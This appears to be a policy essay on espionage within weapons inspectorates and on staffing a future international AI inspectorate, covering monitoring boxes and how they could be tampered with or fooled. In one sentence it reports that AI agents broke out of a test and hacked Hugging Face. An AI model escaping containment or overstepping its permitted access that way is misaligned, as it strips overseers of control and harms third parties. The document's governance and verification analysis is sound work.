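UN contracts would have made no difference to the first phase of Shake the Tree, because Ekéus had approved it. Inspectors employed by the UN could have carried the same scanners, but they would still have needed Britain, Israel or the United States to decode the recordings. The one-way rule would have barred UNMOVIC from handing them over. Blix's refusal to eavesdrop would also have stopped the operation, though a successor could have decided differently.

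The relay antennas are the most important case, because lent technicians reportedly installed them without either chairman's knowledge. UNMOVIC would probably have bought the relay stations and had its own employees install them. Practising on the equipment beforehand would also have made its staff more likely to notice a part that did not belong. An intelligence agency would have had to recruit a UN employee or tamper with the equipment before it arrived, and either would have been harder than lending UNSCOM an engineer.

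UNMOVIC did leave a gap in its protection against spying, because communications specialists were among the few staff it still borrowed from governments. Gellman wrote that the United States had also rigged UNSCOM's office space for eavesdropping, and communications staff worked in the Baghdad office every day. New Zealand, which supplied the operators, shares signals intelligence with the United States and Britain. There is no evidence that its operators misused their position, but a commission worried about a repeat of the antennas would have wanted to put them on its own contracts before other staff.

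UNMOVIC's rules offered least protection against an intelligence officer who concealed his job. Candidates had to compete for posts, so a government could no longer be sure that UNMOVIC would hire its nominee or send that person on a particular mission. But the commission could not easily uncover an intelligence career that a candidate's own government was helping to hide. Article 100 forbids such a person from taking instructions from his government, but it does not help the UN identify him. Duelfer had become convinced that Iraq was paying someone on the UN payroll, so at least one government had probably already evaded the restrictions of a UN contract.

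Most of UNMOVIC's protection therefore came from how it handled information and from owning its equipment. UNSCOM could have banned eavesdropping or ended its dealings with Gateway while keeping its seconded inspectors, and it could have bought its own relay stations once it had oil money. Direct hiring mattered most for the ordinary debriefing of inspectors after missions, which was probably the most common leak and the hardest to trace.

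### Listening from outside

Governments can also spy on an inspectorate without placing anyone inside it. In February 2004 Blix told the Guardian, a British newspaper, that he suspected someone had bugged his UN office and his New York home before the war. A UN team had swept both for listening devices. He admitted he had no conclusive evidence and said his main clue at home, repeated trouble with his telephone, "might have been something trivial". He had gone to a restaurant or out into the street for sensitive conversations.

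Blix had a stronger reason for suspicion about two weeks before the invasion, when John Wolf, the US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, showed him photographs of an Iraqi drone and a cluster bomb. Blix believed the photographs could only have come from inside UNMOVIC, and Wolf would not say how he had got them. Blix thought someone might have broken into the commission's secure fax. He considered it less likely, though possible, that one of his own staff had handed them over, and said "I don't have 100% control of everybody". If a staff member did leak them, it happened even though nearly all of UNMOVIC's staff were on UN contracts.

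The most widely reported claim, that someone recorded Hans Blix's mobile phone each time he entered Iraq, is also one of the weakest. The Irish Times' *Allegations of Hans Blix telephone 'monitoring' emerge* traced it to Andrew Fowler, a reporter at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, who cited a source at Australia's Office of National Assessments, an intelligence agency. Fowler said that the transcripts went to the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, but he did not say who had tapped the phone. Blix thought the story unlikely because he had not used his mobile phone in Iraq, where he assumed that the Iraqis had microphones in the walls.

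Richard Butler was more certain that he had been bugged while at UNSCOM. "Of course I was bugged," he told Australian radio, according to the Independent. He said the people responsible had shown him recordings they had made of others. This is good evidence that governments were intercepting conversations about Iraq, but he only inferred that they were also recording him. The Independent's *UN steps up anti-spying measures as Blix reveals belief he was bugged* reported that Butler had held confidential conversations in Central Park. It also cited intelligence experts who thought that anyone listening to the Secretary-General's calls was far more likely to have intercepted them electronically than to have hidden a microphone in his office.

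The evidence of spying on other people at the UN in these years varies as much:

- In March 2003 the *Observer*, a British newspaper, published a leaked NSA memo about a "surge" in eavesdropping on Security Council delegations, including those of Angola, Chile and Pakistan, before a possible vote on Iraq. Some Americans questioned whether it was genuine. But the British authorities charged Katharine Gun, the translator who had leaked it, under the Official Secrets Act, which they would hardly have done over a forgery. They later dropped the case.
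- In February 2004 Clare Short, a former British cabinet minister, said that British intelligence had spied on Annan and that she had read transcripts of his conversations. Days later she conceded that the transcripts might have concerned Africa, and that the Americans might have supplied them.
- In December 2004 JURIST's *US bugged UN nuclear chief’s phones in ouster bid* (2004) reported that the United States had tapped ElBaradei's telephone calls while trying to remove him as head of the IAEA.

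The memo is the best of this evidence, although it concerned diplomats, not inspectors. Together, the reports make it likely that the United States intercepted some of the inspectorates' communications, but nobody has published an intercept of Blix. Staffing rules could not have prevented the interception, and the one-way rule may even have encouraged it, since a government that could no longer learn about the inspections by asking had more reason to eavesdrop.

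Spying from outside, such as tapping a telephone in New York, can reveal what inspectors think, but it does not use their right of entry to collect secrets inside Iraq. Blix regarded only the place and time of surprise inspections as highly sensitive, and messengers carried that information by hand. Wiretaps in New York therefore give an inspected country less reason to keep inspectors out than antennas on its own hilltops do.

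### The IAEA and Iran

The IAEA has employed its own inspectors for decades. In *Blix Takes Over UN Weapons Inspectors for Iraq* (Aita, 2000), Blix said that its safeguards department, which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, had 600 long-term staff who were international civil servants. He said they had the right style, whereas UNSCOM had started with people on loan and had to develop its own style. The IAEA still borrows some staff, known as cost-free experts, mainly for technical and analytical work.

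Iraq seemed to find the IAEA easier to accept than UNSCOM in 1997, but Iran has not accepted the agency easily. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* that his country's complaints about the agency's handling of confidential information went back more than two decades. In September 2023 Iran withdrew the accreditation of eight top inspectors, some of them French and German. It called this retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to an AFP report in Persian Heritage's *Iran’s Exclusion of Inspectors ‘Extreme, Unjustified,’ UN Watchdog Says*. Although the inspectors worked for the agency, Iran punished them for their governments' actions.

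The accusations became much more serious in June 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined the bombing later that month. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes how Iran responded with military attacks and a political campaign against the agency. The IAEA (2025) reported that by July Iran had adopted a law suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met.

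Much of the evidence that Iran and its supporters have offered is weak. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* describes files that Iran said its agents had taken from Israel. Iranian sources said the files showed "complete coordination" between Israel and the IAEA. Israel Hayom's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* found no concrete evidence in the first batch. One document was an Israeli request to meet Rafael Grossi, now the IAEA's director general, when he chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls. Israel Hayom is an Israeli newspaper with an obvious interest, but a request for a meeting does not prove that anyone passed on secrets. In Iran Front Page's *Iranian MP*, Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of parliament, claimed that searches had found microchips in inspectors'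 shoes. He said he had evidence but did not present any.

One complaint was partly true. In May 2025 two experienced inspectors took papers with design information about the Fordow enrichment plant to Vienna, apparently by accident. The agency returned them promptly and assured Iran that nothing had been compromised, according to FDD (2025), an American think tank critical of Iran's government. Iran withdrew the two inspectors' authorisation in August. The inspectors' agency contracts had not prevented the mistake, and the bombing of Fordow in June made it look much worse.

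Grossi said in June 2025 that the IAEA had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's confidential documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). Iraq had spied on UNSCOM in much the same way.

The accusations have continued through 2026. Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks* reported in March that Iran's mission had objected to Grossi's public remarks about where Iran kept its nuclear materials. Grossi had said that the agency did not know the status of an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan because it had never visited the plant. In September Iran said that earlier breaches of confidentiality had helped saboteurs attack its nuclear facilities, according to *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026) from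 IRNA, Iran's official news agency. The Jerusalem Post reported that month that Iran was refusing access, saying the agency would pass classified information to the countries that had attacked Iran.

In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, called Grossi an "obedient agent" of Iran's enemies. Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet linked to Iran's ally Hezbollah, reported the remark in *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran's Adversaries*. The same month Iran wrote to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on the Iranian nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must protect the information it held. The offer points to a weakness, since inspectors have information that such a buyer would want, and their contracts could not stop someone from trying to buy it.

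Iran's main reason for keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites, however, is the threat of more attacks. It told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the US president was making such threats, according to *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Inspectors had still not entered the bombed sites 17 months after the first strikes.

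That Associated Press article quoted a confidential report that the IAEA had sent to member states the same day. Such leaks are the best documented in the dispute, and Iran has threatened legal action over one of them. The most likely sources are the governments that receive the reports. The agency has to share its findings with them because it answers to them, and its employment contracts do not cover them.

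### Limited terms at the OPCW

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the 1997 treaty banning those weapons, also employs its inspectors directly, but staff can normally serve for no more than seven years in total. The limit spreads posts among more countries, but it also means that inspectors have to think about their next job, which may well be with a government or a company that works for one. Seven years is much longer than a roster contract, but in both cases the inspector will eventually depend on another employer for a salary.

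Outsiders have tried to spy on the OPCW too. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked beside its headquarters in The Hague.

### Fewer leaks or fewer accusations

Direct employment probably reduced actual leaks somewhat, because it ended the routine debriefing of core staff by the governments that paid them. Nobody can say by how much, since a successful leak leaves no public trace and UNMOVIC worked in Iraq for only sixteen weeks. The lack of reports that UNMOVIC inspectors spied is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially since UNSCOM's relay antennas took three years to become public knowledge.

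It is harder to argue that accusations became rarer. In January 2003, six weeks after UNMOVIC's inspectors arrived, Saddam Hussein accused them in a speech of doing intelligence work. Iran has accused the IAEA of the same thing for years. In both countries the accusations increased as the threat of attack grew.

The content of the accusations changed. In 1997 Aziz could point out that Americans in senior posts at UNSCOM worked for a government that wanted to overthrow his. Iran's recent complaints concern Grossi's conduct, leaked reports, Israeli intelligence and the nationality of inspectors, but seldom who pays them. Direct hiring removed one good reason for suspicion. Other governments could dismiss the claim about shoe microchips more easily than they could have dismissed a complaint about an inspector on the CIA's payroll.

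### The records that could settle it

The story of the relay antennas still rests on Gellman's unnamed sources and unpublished documents. UNSCOM's files could help to test it, since they should show which technicians governments lent, who approved the designs and sites of the stations, and what the director of operations complained about. UNMOVIC took over these files, and the UN has kept them since UNMOVIC closed.

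In the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007), Council members suggested restricting "confidential" information in the archives for 30 years and "strictly confidential" information for 60. The UN normally opens its records after 20 years unless they are strictly confidential, according to UN Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions*. The letter doesn't specify when the restriction periods start. If they start when each document was written, the Secretary-General could already review confidential papers from 1996, the year the relay stations went up. If they start in 2007, the first review will come in 2037, and strictly confidential papers will stay restricted until 2067.

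Even then the papers will not open automatically. The Secretary-General will review them every five years and consult any government that supplied information in confidence. He may then recommend release to the Council, where any single member can block it. The United States could therefore oppose release both as a supplier of information and as a permanent member. Governments and international organisations can ask for earlier access, and a three-person committee considers each request, but the letter makes no such provision for historians or journalists.

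In July 2009 the UN Secretariat published a Secretary-General's bulletin on UNMOVIC's records, and the UN still lists the bulletin as active. Researchers also cannot currently use the UN Archives reading room in New York, which closed on 1 June 2026 to prepare for a move. UN Archives does not expect to reopen it before 2028. The files may have gaps, because the commissions lost some documents and others were stolen.

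UNSCOM's archive could show who had the opportunity to hide antennas, but probably not whether they did, because the operation was meant to be hidden from UNSCOM. The records that could settle the question belong to the NSA, the CIA and the Pentagon. A 2009 executive order requires US agencies to declassify most historical records after 25 years, which for papers from 1996 meant 2021. But agencies can withhold records that would reveal intelligence sources or methods, as a plan for hiding antennas almost certainly would. No agency has officially released such a plan.

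Researchers could use the many Iraqi government documents that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion to test Ekéus's objection that Iraqi agents would have found the antennas. If the security services did find an antenna, their reports may be among those documents.

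## Staffing an international AI inspectorate

No international body inspects AI developers. Researchers who propose one mostly want it to enforce limits on training, the process that produces an AI model. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips inside, check what the chips were doing and compare the results with the owner's declaration.

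At first, inspectors would have to do much of this in person. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the best technical checks did not work yet, but that physical inspections could often replace them. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also treats physical inspection as usable now, though labour-intensive and not continuous. An inspectorate set up soon would therefore need many people, and governments would have to agree on who employed them.

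### What the proposals say about inspectors

The most detailed proposal comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone can do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft agreement with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned the largest training runs and required permission for medium-sized ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

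Many of the inspectors would represent the American and Chinese governments. A medium-sized training run could not begin until inspectors from both countries were on site and had approved it in writing. The two governments would also supply auditors to work inside organisations that might be doing banned research. The team for a surprise visit to a suspected site would need approval from both the inspected country and the country that asked for the visit.

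A technical body would coordinate all this. The United States and China would appoint its head for four years, could recall that person early, and would fund its regular budget. But Scher and colleagues do not say how the body would recruit its own staff, whether it would hire or borrow them, or whether they could go straight back to a government or company afterwards. They also do not say who would pay the inspectors sent by the two governments. They cite the confidentiality duties of IAEA staff as a precedent, but their draft has no equivalent of Article 100.

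Unlike UNMOVIC, which had a one-way rule on intelligence, the draft's technical body would pass everything it received or produced to Washington and Beijing, and could not "filter or withhold information" from them. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on reaching their own conclusions, so they want each to have the full record. The one apparent exception is tests of AI models, where governments might receive only a summary of the results and would not get access to models they had not trained. The draft does not explain how this fits with the duty to pass on everything. Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak sensitive information, but think the danger from superintelligence justifies the risk. They cite UNSCOM as a precedent for using force against a country that obstructs inspectors, but do not discuss the spying.

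The technical body would also lead development of monitoring tools, with help from member states. These might include cameras, instruments that measure power use and network traffic, and devices on the chips. The draft does not specify which country or company would build them.

Other proposals focus on what inspectors would examine. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that an international agency could eventually inspect the largest groups of chips. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might open only a few randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends cameras that reveal tampering, like those the IAEA uses, and checks of building designs for hidden rooms. In describing these checks, neither paper discusses who would employ the inspectors or make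 the cameras.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

For now, the nearest equivalent to AI inspectors is outside evaluators, who test companies' models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, promised to let evaluators work inside the company. Its rival OpenAI soon promised the same. Anthropic said that the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training and talk to staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

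On 29 September President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess its safety controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that auditors would send their findings to a committee of the company's board, and that the signatories did not create a common auditor appointed by the government.

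The table lists only the terms reported in Business Standard, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. METR, which appears twice, is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and how risky they are.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
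| Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled when Anthropic announced the arrangement |
| METR and other non-profits inside Anthropic (under discussion) | The non-profits | Anthropic | What they decide to publish, if they have worked with Anthropic before |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Not announced by October | OpenAI | Their findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
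| METR and Redwood Research, investigating OpenAI's July 2026 hacking incident | METR says it took no payment from OpenAI | OpenAI | Their findings, after OpenAI removed non-public information |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Left open | Each company | Reports go to a board committee; publication left open |

The companies and the evaluators argued about disclosure for weeks. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. Reuters did not report which rule would apply to Faculty. OpenAI said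 it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A person who knew about earlier evaluations said that the information a company most wants to protect can be what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

Anthropic's choice of Faculty shows how a company can have leverage over its inspectors without giving them instructions. Faculty's parent, Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator in Accenture's position can lose much more than the evaluation contract if the company dislikes its report. Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because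 the work was urgent, and that the money should eventually come from governments or a common fund.

Evaluators who take no money from a company still depend on it for access. In July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings. But according to Reuters, they also said that when deciding what to write and what to leave out, they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. This admission is good evidence that access can influence a report, because it reflected badly on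 METR and Redwood.

The companies have their own reason to be wary, since an evaluator could take what he learns to a rival. They were discussing whether to have employees watch embedded evaluators at work and bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By October OpenAI had dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Even if OpenAI was right, its remaining employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

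Governments have begun to take a role. In September California's governor signed two laws, one creating a framework for independent organisations that check AI companies and the other a state register of AI auditors. A bill introduced in Congress in July would set up similar organisations nationwide, licensed by the government. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, which was due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027. In mid-November Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that the companies were still doing much of the testing themselves.

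### How the problem differs from Iraq

The Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq after a war, but it could not impose them on the United States or China, because each has a veto. Both would have to consent, and both would want a say in who the inspectors were. Butler refused to let Iraq exclude Americans, but MIRI's draft would let an inspected country reject the team for a surprise visit. It would also require the United States and China to agree to every such visit, so either could block a surprise inspection of its own data centres. The IAEA's experience with Iran suggests that governments may also use their right to reject inspectors to retaliate.

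The governments that lent inspectors to UNSCOM did not have to admit Iraqi inspectors in return. In an AI inspectorate, the United States and China would each send inspectors to the other, which might restrain them both. A government that used its inspectors to steal secrets could expect the other to do the same or to expel them. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Soviet missile treaties of 1987 and 1991 as precedents for parties verifying each other's compliance. But this restraint would work only between countries that inspect each other. A smaller country with a few large data centres and no inspectors of its own would be in a position much more like Iraq's.

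UNSCOM's experts mostly came from government laboratories and armed forces, whereas the people who know how to train a leading AI model mostly work for a few companies. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in papers and announcements by six leading developers. They estimated from this that the top companies employ about 5,000 such researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments have some experts, but a government that wanted to lend an inspector who knew the latest methods would often have to borrow one from a company. Independent evaluators could supply only a few, as METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

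An inspector who came from a company might favour it, or pass it information from inspections of its competitors. Article 100 would forbid UN staff to take a company's instructions, but it does not forbid companies to try to influence them. An AI inspectorate outside the UN would need its own version of the article, which could also forbid such attempts.

Not every inspector would need to be a leading AI researcher. An experienced data-centre engineer could count chips, check seals and measure a building's electricity use. Inspectors would need rarer skills to read training code and decide whether it used a forbidden method, as MIRI's draft requires for medium-sized runs. Judging how dangerous a finished model is would be harder still. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, as saying that nobody has worked out how to evaluate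 even the simplest AI effectively, and that results get less accurate as systems become more complex.

Inspectors could also steal different things from an AI developer than from Iraq. Iraq had to give up the weapons that UNSCOM was looking for, but an AI developer would keep most of what inspectors saw and would want to keep profiting from it. The most valuable item is a model's weights, the hundreds of billions of numbers, or more, that training produces. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model, but nobody could memorise them, so a thief would need a device or a network connection.

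Training methods are harder to protect because an inspector can remember the main idea without writing anything down. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Its inventors published it, but a company that made a similar discovery today might keep it secret.

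### One visit to a data centre

Suppose country A has a data centre with 20,000 AI chips and has declared that it uses them only to run existing models for customers. Training with current methods needs much more traffic between chips than running a finished model does, so country B has built boxes that measure this traffic. Six inspectors, two of them from B, arrive to check the boxes and collect the readings.

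The first way information could leave is through the inspectors. As they walk past the racks, they see how A has connected its chips, which suppliers it uses and how much spare capacity it has. If they also have to check training code, they may learn methods A's companies have kept secret. Under MIRI's draft, they could not take away data or storage devices, and A could supervise and log what they read. A's staff could also accompany them, as the AI companies are considering for embedded evaluators. This would slow the team and show A what the inspectors suspected.

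None of these precautions affects what an inspector remembers. The inspectorate could bar inspectors from working for A's rivals for some years, but the best researchers might then refuse the job. It could also send people who know how to spot a broken seal but would not understand the training code. That would protect A's methods well, but the team might not recognise an unfamiliar form of cheating.

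The boxes could leak much more than the people. B's engineers might have added a hidden function that copied the traffic between chips, including parts of a model's weights, and stored it or sent it out. Gellman reported that American technicians had similarly hidden antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations. MIRI's draft would allow devices that let the coalition's leaders switch off chips remotely. A country that secretly controlled such a device could also shut down another country's data centre.

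To guard against this, B could deliver 50 boxes when the data centre needs 20. A would take apart a random selection and install others. B could not know which boxes A would open, so it would risk discovery if it had tampered with more than a few. The installed boxes would have no outside connection, and inspectors would read them on site. Cameras and seals would show whether A had interfered with them.

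Each of these measures has drawbacks. A's engineers would need weeks or months to examine the design, and would have to repeat the work whenever B improved the box. They would also learn how the box worked, which would help them fool it if A wanted to cheat. Without an outside connection, nobody would learn of a forbidden training run until the next visit, so the choice is partly between the risk of spying and the risk of a late warning.

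Someone still has to interpret the readings. If only B's national laboratory can do this, the inspectors must give it the full record, which might show when A's customers are most active, when A adds chips and what sort of models it runs. B could also withhold some of the results, as the NSA reportedly did with its recordings of Iraqi radio traffic. The inspectorate could instead have its own analysts process the readings inside A's data centre and take away only the conclusion. A would keep the full record under a joint seal in case of a dispute.

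This would protect A well, but the inspectorate would need analysts about as good as B's. They would work more slowly because they would have only the equipment they could bring, and a short conclusion might omit the unusual detail that exposed a new method of cheating. If A and B were the United States and China, MIRI's draft would also undermine the arrangement, since it would require the technical body to give both governments any information it took away.

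The danger is greatest when B supplies the inspectors, the boxes and the laboratory, because nobody else could then notice that something was wrong. The inspectorate could have a different country's engineers install B's boxes and a third country's laboratory check a sample of the readings. The inspectorate would lose little skill this way if several countries had the necessary experts, but a great deal if only two did, and most of the leading AI companies are now American or Chinese.

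### Lent, hired or mixed

An inspectorate could borrow its staff from governments, hire them itself, or hire a permanent core and call up others from a roster. The case for borrowing staff is much stronger for an AI inspectorate than it was by the end of UNSCOM. Scher and colleagues want inspectors in every data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalent chips on the first day of the agreement, and monitoring of all groups of more than 1,000 such chips by the tenth. No new organisation could recruit people that fast, let alone train them in a course like UNMOVIC's.

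Lending inspectors would also be more honest between the United States and China than it was in Iraq, because an American inspector would openly represent Washington instead of claiming to be neutral. Washington would also be more likely to believe his report than a stranger's. The argument is weaker for other countries, which would have to admit inspectors who worked for a more powerful government, and perhaps for a company that competed with their own.

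For those countries, direct hiring would remove a good reason for suspicion. It also suits the work, because someone has to stay in or near the data centres for years, and an inspector who knows a building will notice when something has changed. Recruitment would be difficult, because an inspectorate would compete for people with some of the richest companies in the world. Its experts' knowledge would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year, so someone who left a leading company three years earlier might not recognise the latest methods.

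A strict agreement would reduce both problems. If governments banned the most advanced research, the methods would change more slowly and some researchers would lose their jobs. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. The inspectorate would be an obvious employer for unemployed AI researchers, though Scher and colleagues do not suggest hiring them as inspectors. Under a looser agreement that let companies keep developing new models, most of these researchers would stay in their jobs.

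A mixed staff lets the inspectorate match each person's contract to the information that person can see. Permanent employees could lead the teams, look after the monitoring devices and analyse the readings. The inspectorate would call on specialists from the roster only for rare skills, such as reading the code for a new training method, and would show them only that code. People on the roster would have to disclose their employers and shareholdings, and could not inspect a competitor of a company that paid them.

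These rules would leave few eligible inspectors. Nearly all of the few hundred people who know the newest methods best have ties to competitors of the companies they would inspect. The inspectorate could recruit from universities and non-profit evaluators, whose researchers are fewer and often less familiar with the latest secret work, or it could accept company researchers and rely on time limits and supervision. Roster members would also take what they remembered back to their usual jobs, as UNMOVIC's did.

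The mixed model looks best for an agreement with many members, because most of the routine work needs engineers whom an inspectorate could hire and train. In an agreement between the United States and China alone, both governments would probably insist on sending their own people, and each could retaliate if the other abused the arrangement. A larger agreement might also have to start with inspectors lent by governments, since its first inspections could not wait for new staff to be trained. Its members could then set a date by which every lent inspector had to sign a contract with the inspectorate or leave.
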